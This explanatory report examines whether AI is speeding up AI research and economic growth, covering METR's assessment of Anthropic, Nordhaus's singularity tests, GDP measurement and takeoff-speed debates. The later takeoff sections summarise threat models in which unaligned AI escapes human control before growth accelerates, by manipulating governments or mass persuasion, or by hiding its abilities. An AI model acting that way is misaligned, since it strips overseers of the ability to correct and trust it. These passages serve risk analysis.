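The proofs are public, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own research, and data on unreleased models can completely change the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone with data only on Anthropic's public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Before METR's study, Ryan Greenblatt, who had followed the question closely from outside the companies, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

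METR saw far more evidence than the public can. Anthropic gave it measurements from both stages of training, the computing power used for each kind of work, scores for internal models, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

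A company may overstate how fast its research is moving to help sell shares, or understate it to avoid triggering obligations under its own safety rules. Anthropic's rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Its share-offering documents stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, using only the public version of METR's report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

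Companies could make outside checks easier without giving away their methods. Each could publish a curve of its own models' loss on a fixed body of text, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. The curves would show whether a company's progress was speeding up or slowing down, even though figures from different companies aren't comparable.

Outsiders can also watch public contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's *Notes* include an analysis of the improvements, sorted by who contributed them. No company can redact the results, but the contest uses small models, so it misses methods that help only in the largest training runs.

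## What would growth and productivity statistics show, and what do they show now?

Governments publish growth and productivity figures every quarter, whereas AI companies can withhold evidence about their own research. Some definitions of transformative AI require it to have changed the economy, and these figures are the most direct way to check whether it has. A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should eventually make output grow much faster, though the statistics might not capture it.

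### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, asked whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", in which ever-faster improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate without limit. He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year and looked for signs that should appear before growth reached it.

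The argument starts from a standard equation:

output growth = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Effective capital counts the quality of machines as well as their number. The weight α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and economists usually estimate it from the capital share, the part of national income paid to owners of capital. If effective capital grows by 5% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 2% a year when α is 0.4 and by 4% when α is 0.8. Investing the extra output in more machines then raises growth again.

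Whether α rises depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital (computers and software), which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by shifting so much work to machines that capital's share of income rises. If it is below 1, labour limits output, capital's share falls, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops affecting overall growth.

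Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years, once nearly all income went to capital. Wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80, so pay can rise even as labour's share of income collapses.

Nordhaus then ran six tests on American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
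|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share | Positive: up about half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital making up more of all capital | Positive, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen |
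| Hidden gains from computing showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. Extending the recent rise in the capital share put that date at about 2100, give or take 20 years, and extending the rise in information capital put it more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

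The tests are more useful than the dates, which come from straight-line projections. Such projections assume no acceleration, but the singularity hypothesis predicts it. In Nordhaus's simulation, a straight-line projection from the early decades would have given a badly wrong date for when growth takes off.

If machines could do every job, growth could accelerate without a gradual rise in the capital share beforehand. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers robots that can produce everything, including more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year and the economy devotes a fraction s of its output to building them, the robot population and output both grow at a rate of s × A. If s is 20% and A is 1, they grow 20% a year without further inventions. Better robots raise A, so growth accelerates.

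*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a range of economic models in which AI that replaces labour typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. Growth speeds up further if AI also produces new knowledge. Labour productivity rises almost automatically in these models, because output grows while people work the same hours or fewer.

### Forecasts from 0.1 to 30 points a year

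Economists disagree about how much AI will raise growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts for the next decade in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is near the bottom of that range, expecting AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecasts about half a percentage point a year, and the bank Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 points. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has published scenarios in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year.

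Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07% a year and Korinek's is 18%, so the annual effects differ by a factor of more than 200. AI Frontiers describes the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. After ten years of 18% growth, the economy would be more than five times its original size.

Much of the disagreement is about which work AI can take over. Acemoglu thinks that AI learns quickly when success is easy to measure, but that nursing, teaching and skilled trades depend heavily on context. On that basis, he estimates that AI affects only about 5% of output. Korinek sees task difficulty as a continuum, with AI steadily becoming able to do harder tasks. The OECD and Goldman Sachs differ mainly over how much regulation, liability and inertia will slow adoption.

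The highest forecasts also assume that AI will speed up innovation. Without that, even a very useful technology raises the level of output and then stops adding to growth. If AI made every worker 10% more productive over ten years, growth would be about one percentage point higher for that decade and then return to its old rate. If AI kept speeding up innovation, growth could keep rising.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but most forecasts of explosive growth are for later years. Acemoglu would expect a year of 2% growth, but it could also occur in Korinek's scenarios before growth accelerates.

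### Inside Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of the American economy. In mid-2026, the lab renamed the project from the Takeoff Tracker to the Transformation Tracker.

The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The researchers left out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because neither has a reliable, regularly updated series. They also left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It would rise if companies built huge numbers of machines before output responded, and it would fall later if each machine produced more and more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared.

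To judge whether an indicator is unusually high, the researchers compare it with simulated values, in five steps:

1. They convert each share p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how long departures from the trend tend to last.
3. They simulate alternative histories with the same properties and refit the trend to each, to allow for errors in the original estimate.
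4. From each refitted trend they simulate the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
5. They compare the one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations.

A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence of transformation. A reading from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence, one between the 20th and 80th is neutral, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence.

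In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. In its 1 July update, the lab changed its rating for real interest rates from neutral to mild, leaving six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong. The researchers saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

Chance alone would produce some positive readings. If the 12 indicators were independent and still varied around their 2010 levels, an average of 2.4 would be at or above the 80th percentile in any month, and 0.6 at or above the 95th. In June, five were at or above the 80th percentile, including two at or above the 95th. Under those assumptions, five or more would reach the 80th percentile about 7% of the time, and six or more, as in July, about 2% of the time. But the indicators are not independent. Three measure information capital in different ways, and output growth and labour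 productivity tend to rise together, so several can easily be high at once.

A more basic problem is that the two series with strong readings, the capital share and the share of software and research in businesses' fixed assets, are both continuing their historical upward trends, according to the researchers' own notes. The simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, so a series can reach the 95th percentile just by rising at its old pace. For example, if a share had always risen by 0.3 points a year and the simulated values had a standard deviation of 2 points, then by 2026 the share would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level without any change in its pace. The 95th percentile would be only 3.3 points above that level.

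The researchers chose this method because they regard a lasting rise as evidence in itself. It suits measuring how far the economy has moved towards one run by capital, but it doesn't help identify AI as the cause. The capital share in Nordhaus's data was already rising years before ChatGPT. Apart from the two strong indicators, four of the other ten were mild in July. Chance would produce at least four about 12% of the time, even if the indicators were independent.

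The neutral readings are more informative. They include output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth not explained by more labour or more capital), which measure the expected results of transformation most directly. Two others track whether machines are starting to be built without human work. For the first, the researchers estimate what share of each dollar spent on electronics eventually goes to owners of capital along the supply chain, including the makers of the parts and of the machines that make the parts. At 100%, machines would be building machines with no paid human work. The electronics share has been flat or falling slightly. The second reading, the highest such share in any industry, is below its peak from earlier in the century.

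### How a boom can vanish from the growth rate

Even an enormous increase in what AI produces may hardly affect real GDP growth, because of how statisticians add up different goods. They can't add haircuts to software directly, so they average the growth rates and weight each good by its share of spending:

real growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose people spend 10% of their money on written documents and 90% on everything else. AI doubles the output of documents every year, and their price falls by 75% a year. Spending on documents halves each year, because people buy twice as many at a quarter of the price. They spend the savings on everything else, but this raises its prices, so its output still grows by only 2% a year.

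| Year | Documents' share of spending at the start | Documents' contribution to growth | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 5 points | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 points | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.02 points | 2.0% |

After ten years people have over a thousand times as many documents, but the growth rate is back to 2%. The table uses the shares at the start of each year. American statisticians combine results calculated with the shares at the start and end of the period, which would reduce first-year growth from 11.8% to about 8%.

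The result depends on how far the price falls. If it only halved each year, spending on documents would stay at 10% of the total, and documents would add ten points to growth every year. The real economy has been closer to the table. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 points a year. But information services such as telecommunications gained share as their prices fell.

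New goods can even reduce measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People have just as much food as before and now have music as well. But once they spend half their money on music, measured growth falls to 3%, and it continues towards 1% as music takes up more of their spending.

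Growth could also look ordinary throughout a technological explosion if AI made one good after another practically free and people kept shifting their spending to goods that were still expensive. Spending on books already works this way. Anyone can download as many copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

Trammell, who is on the Stanford tracker's research team, does not think this is the most likely outcome. GDP is still a good way to compare countries, or decades within one country, and machines that could do everything would also speed up the production of new goods. Trammell's median estimate is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate. For a fully automated economy, Trammell's middle 50% range is from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

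Even so, the possibility makes ordinary growth weaker evidence against transformation, especially if prices are collapsing in the industries that use AI most.

### Output that never enters the accounts

GDP counts purchases, so it leaves out most of the value people get from free AI. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), a paper on measuring transformative AI, reports that about 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users were paying for its standard plan in May 2025. More than 95% of users therefore made no purchase that would count in consumer spending.

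Free AI is less of a measurement problem when people use it at work. If a company writes its reports faster with a free chatbot, the statistics should still show more output or fewer hours worked. Nordhaus made the same point about computers, arguing that missed improvements matter mainly in goods and services that consumers buy directly.

Statisticians also find it hard to measure improvements in quality. They often measure health care output by its cost or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis at the same price adds nothing to recorded output. An equally good diagnosis at a lower price may reduce it. Many countries value public services by their cost, so if AI let a tax office handle the same number of cases with half the staff, its recorded output could fall. Coyle and Poquiz expect that AI could sometimes make people better off while measured output declines.

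Coyle and Poquiz also expect official statistics to show a transformation only after long delays, because statisticians have to update their categories first. During the Industrial Revolution, tables of what industries buy and sell would have shown factories using more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not that factories had replaced cottage workshops. Showing that would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers. For AI, they recommend collecting data on the tasks people do and how long they take.

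Surveys can help value free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up. The Stanford researchers plan to add such estimates to their tracker. A complete account would also need to subtract the harms from AI that GDP leaves out. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists the greater risk of cyberattacks as one of them.

Missing output could easily hide an AI effect on growth of half a percentage point a year, but hardly a singularity. If true growth were 20% and measured growth 2%, statisticians would have to be missing new output worth about 18% of GDP every year. The shrinking weights in the documents example are a more serious problem, because they can make growth look ordinary even when statisticians count everything correctly.

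The figures also change after publication. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), then at 2.2% in its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised this to 4.3% a month later, in November. Annual rates exaggerate such changes, because they show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The November revision raised estimated output for the quarter by only about 0.2%, but it would have reversed the result of a bet on whether growth would exceed 4%.

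### The latest American figures

The newest figures look strong, especially the single-quarter ones. The GDP figures come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The others come from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in December and whose productivity figures cover businesses outside farming.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
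|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Labour productivity growth, third quarter, annual rate | 4.9% | Highest since 2020 |
| Labour productivity growth over the past year | 2.4% | First estimate: 2.1% |
| Average labour productivity growth since late 2019 | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019; 2.2% since 1947 |
| Labour's share of output | 52.7% | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

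Over a full year, growth was unremarkable. GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) and 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Including the next two quarters, growth for the year was about 2.2%, roughly a ninth of Nordhaus's threshold.

Productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic, but only slightly faster than its average rate since 1947. It grew faster still as personal computers and the internet spread, averaging 3.15% a year from 1996 to 2003, according to CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*. A threshold of 3% productivity growth for transformative AI would therefore have produced a false alarm in the 1990s.

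The record low in the labour share is what Nordhaus's model predicts, but capital's share is still far below the test's 80% threshold. If all income that doesn't go to workers counts as capital income, capital's share is 47.3%. At the rate of increase Nordhaus used, 0.47 points a year, it would take about 70 more years to reach 80%. That would be in the 2090s, close to his original estimate, despite a decade of remarkable progress in AI.

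### How much of the growth comes from AI?

AI can raise GDP because people produce more by using it or because companies spend money on building it. Building a new data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the AI inside. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate that AI-related activity could be driving about a third of American growth. Brown attributes part of the November revision to investment in AI and software, but neither this nor the PYMNTS estimate is evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

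Several economists doubt that it has done so on a large scale. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines the rise in productivity growth from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. According to a summary in Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), it attributes the rise to companies keeping more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later letting the surplus shrink. Without any new technology, a company that kept 105 people for the work of 100 and got rid of the surplus over four years would record about 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly the size of the national increase.

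Two further findings from the analysis support this explanation. Industries that had kept more surplus staff had larger productivity gains, while none of six measures of AI adoption had a statistically significant effect. Labour productivity rose by 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies used their workers and machines, rose by only 0.07%.

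These findings make a large AI effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Any error in measuring output carries over directly into estimates of total factor productivity. Between November and December, BLS raised its estimate of the past year's labour productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, about four times the 0.07% in question. An industry comparison could also easily miss a modest effect while most companies hardly use AI.

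In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve similarly found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent improvement probably came from developments before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Other Federal Reserve research, described in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), attributes much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. But the CSIS analysis found that growth in capital had slowed, so those who doubt that AI caused the improvement disagree about what did.

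Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives AI a little more credit. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). By Furman's calculation, productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period. That is about four points more in total than if it had kept growing at the earlier rate of 1.5% a year, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of the improvement.

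Furman expects the effect to grow because most companies have not yet adopted AI seriously and some are still losing time learning to use it. Perhaps 10% have already made large gains. Furman forecasts productivity growth of about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article and calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Mihov spoke in July, before the strong third quarter.

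In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office included a specific boost from AI in its official budget forecasts for the first time. According to Huxiu, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth alters the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

More data will test the surplus-staff explanation, because a company can shed its surplus only once. If productivity keeps growing by 2.4% a year or more through the late 2020s, that explanation will become hard to defend. But measuring AI's own contribution from national figures could take far longer. If annual productivity growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a lasting ten-point rise in the growth rate would be obvious in the first year. A one-point rise would take about seven years to exceed two standard errors, and a rise of 0.1 points would take more than 600.

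## Could AI be transformative years before the economy shows it?

American output grew by about 2.2% in the year to September 2026, an ordinary rate. That is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but AI could change the world's future before it changes the growth rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that it probably would, and he wanted forecasters to stop dating transformative AI by economic growth. Economists who study earlier technologies also expect a long delay before growth rises, but many of them conclude that AI has changed little so far.

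### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo was writing about the risk that people lose control of the future to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with theirs. For anyone trying to prevent this, the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. It might come when a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course.

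Better AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth. But the two might require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. They would arrive together only if the abilities were closely related and the delays about equal, and Kokotajlo saw no reason to assume either. By faster growth Kokotajlo meant about 9% a year or more for the world. The point of no return could come first for several reasons:

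- **Cost.** New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in many jobs. A political faction might happily pay a million dollars a day for one system that could bring it to power.
- **Time.** Faster growth requires new products, robots and factories, and the firms that make them have to compete with established ones. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
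- **Weak opposition.** An unaligned AI might only have to persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who warned about it.
- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market.
- **Damage to public reasoning.** People could use AI for persuasion on such a scale that societies became unable to govern AI sensibly.

Kokotajlo called the list a brainstorm and gave none of the scenarios a probability. Having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one happens before growth speeds up. But a critic could list similar ways for growth to come first, and Kokotajlo accepted that this was possible too. The argument is therefore better at showing that growth is an unreliable guide than at showing which will come first.

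The historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concluded that other peoples had lost most of their chance to change the outcome well before the change showed up in the growth rate.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects growth to accelerate first, objected to this example because growth had already picked up in some of the leading countries. Britain's population, a rough guide to output at the time, grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than growth in the world total, and that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to.

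In a later review of the post, Kokotajlo stood by both of its main claims and thought most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where the point of no return comes first. The two had discussed it, but neither had persuaded the other.

### Four years to double, then one

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than the Industrial Revolution did.

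Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build, so someone builds it first. AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful system would still transform the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Christiano's later debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that AI companies will look for every easy way to make their products more useful, which leaves few huge improvements to stumble on. Christiano also told Kokotajlo that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy one version and speed up growth before a much better version existed.

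History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution therefore fits the pattern. Estimates of prehistoric output are too rough for us to conclude much from the exceptions.

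Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look ordinary almost until the end. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but a dangerous AI could act without their approval. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments might also block innovations in housing and medicine that AI had already made possible. An AI that intended harm might also hide its abilities. And progress that is smooth on one scale can have sudden effects. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 might lead only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform the world.

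Gradual progress could fail Christiano's test even without regulation or deception. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but have little effect on total output until just before it dominated it. A comment on that post offers a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table also assumes that human output grows by 2.5% a year.

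| Years after AI output equals human output | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 90.6 | 1.2 | 91.8 | 3% |
| −3 | 92.9 | 3.7 | 96.6 | 5% |
| −2 | 95.2 | 11.1 | 106.3 | 10% |
| −1 | 97.6 | 33.3 | 130.9 | 23% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 102.5 | 300 | 402.5 | 101% |

This takeoff counts as slow because output more than doubles in the four years to year 0 and then doubles again in one year. Yet growth is only about 3% five years before the end of the table. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, growth would go from about 4% to 14% to 100% in consecutive years, and output would not double over four years before it doubled in one. In this model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows no more than about threefold a year.

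Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions that would help people prepare: small failures to learn from, widespread concern about AI, variety among the systems, several competing developers and a world already in visible upheaval. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, all of these are present, but technology spreads so slowly that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between. In another, a government-backed project builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so growth rises gradually after people have lost control. Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to what safety researchers care about, but they lack precise resolution criteria, as Kokotajlo conceded, so Christiano's definition is much easier to bet on.

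### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

Economists have documented long delays between earlier inventions and their effects on growth. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920.

Factory owners first tried to electrify by replacing the steam engine and keeping everything else, including the belts and shafts that carried its power around the building. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared this to the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. Factories benefited from electricity once owners put motors wherever they needed power and planned their layout around the flow of work. Learning to do this took about 40 years and required new ways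 of training and hiring people. American manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s.

Computers followed a similar course. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then rose above 3% in a boom that began about 15 years after the IBM PC and 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor.

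A new technology can even lower output at first. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, quoted a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which explains that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring. They may therefore reduce output, productivity and employment at first. Economists call the dip and the later rise the productivity J-curve.

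Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm moves eight of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 92 for three years. In the fourth year all 100 return to production with methods that are 20% more productive, and output rises to 120. Statisticians would record an 8% fall in productivity and then a 30% rise. If they counted the redesign work as output, they would record no fall and then a 20% rise.

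Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who developed the idea, estimated that counting such hidden investment related to computers would put American total factor productivity about 16% above the official level by the end of 2017.

If a fifth of American firms moved 8% of their staff in this way in the same year, national output would be 1.6% lower, enough to cancel most of a year's normal growth. There was no such dip in 2026, when labour productivity rose by 2.4%. Either few firms are reorganising on this scale, or gains elsewhere are hiding the lost output. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak growth should say how long they expect the weakness to last, because otherwise the J-curve could excuse any disappointing figure.

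### Why "normal" technology can take decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor built their account of AI around this history. They call AI a normal technology but expect its effects to be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that these effects will unfold "over decades."

Their framework has four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what to do with the products, and organisations change how they work. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where coding agents spread unusually early. Coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work before the agents arrived, and deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result still take as long as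 they did then. Some stages are slower still in medicine, where trials of a new treatment can involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI designs the drug.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology". Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise and make other investments to make use of them. Hanson expects the same of AI, and would watch GDP growth and the share of people in the workforce for signs of a bigger change. Neither he nor Narayanan would count a very capable model in a laboratory as a transformation.

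Unreliability further delays AI's effect on the economy. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. The benchmarks the group examined did not distinguish between these two cases.

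Infante, in *When will AI transform the economy*, worked out what errors would cost a firm that translates books. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000, to translate a book of 5,000 sentences. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, plus the usual time for each sentence that needs redoing. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, and the AI itself costs almost nothing. These assumptions give the following results:

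| Sentences the AI translates correctly | Cost if nobody checks | Cost if people check and correct | Human hours under the cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $125,000 | $15,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $25,000 | $7,800 | 130 |
| 97% | $7,500 | $6,540 | 109 |
| 98% | $5,000 | $6,360 | 0 |
| 99% | $2,500 | $6,180 | 0 |

The human work on each book falls from 109 hours to none as the AI's accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, but the firm's cost falls by less than a quarter. The $50 penalty is arbitrary, and real tasks vary enough that the change would be less abrupt across a whole economy. Still, the model shows how years of modest savings could precede a sudden change in who does the work, even if the AI improves gradually.

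The case for slow diffusion is strongest when thousands of firms each have to change how they work, but the political adviser Kokotajlo describes needs only one customer. If diffusion takes decades, there is even more time for a point of no return to come before growth speeds up, so both Hanson's view of the economy and Kokotajlo's view of the danger could be right.

They still disagree about whether AI could gain that kind of power while people and organisations control how it is used. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor leave "superintelligent" AI out of their account of how people and AI will divide work because they consider the usual concept incoherent. Narayanan also limits the framework to the period before any discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, but he doubts that such a milestone would quickly put everyone out of work.

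### Is AI spreading faster?

Andrew McAfee, a researcher on technology and business whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Its use has spread quickly. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The figure was about 20% for personal computers three years after the IBM PC, and about 30% for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

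People used AI in less than 6% of all working hours. If it made them 30% more productive in those hours, it would raise national output by less than 2%. Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. Around the start of 2026, about 18% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used it. Electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power 18 years after Edison's power station opened. AI is ahead of that pace, though a business can count as a user without reorganising anything.

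AI might also do some of the reorganising. A commenter on Hanson's post thought this was possible but a long way off. By 2026 agents could already do part of it, because they could complete software projects that would take a skilled person days. For example, they could rewrite a firm's old programs or connect its databases, which used to be a large part of the cost of adopting new technology. They still could not make a regulator approve a product or a manager give up a department. New firms built around AI avoid some of these obstacles, but they need time to take customers from established competitors.

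Infante estimates that the Industrial Revolution took about 150 years and the computer revolution about 60, and guesses that AI might take 15, though 10 or 30 would not be surprising. *why i think ai take off is relatively slow* also predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, but argues against confident forecasts of growth far from 2% a year. North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet its growth has been far from 2% in few of those years. This record is a good reason to doubt any particular forecast of explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence that such growth cannot happen, because the world's growth rate has risen tenfold before.

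### What ordinary growth in 2026 can rule out

None of these writers gave a growth forecast for 2026 in the works described here, so we have to infer one from their views. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected capable models, wide but shallow use and growth near its usual rate, which is what happened. Kokotajlo would also have expected ordinary growth, because it can continue until after the point of no return. We therefore learn almost nothing from the GDP figures about which view is right.

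Evidence from AI research distinguishes the two views a little better. Kokotajlo's list included a scenario in which AI speeds up research so much that a dangerous system appears before earlier inventions have had time to raise economic growth. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before fits the early part of that scenario. The finding is less decisive against Narayanan's view, because he expected AI to improve quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check.

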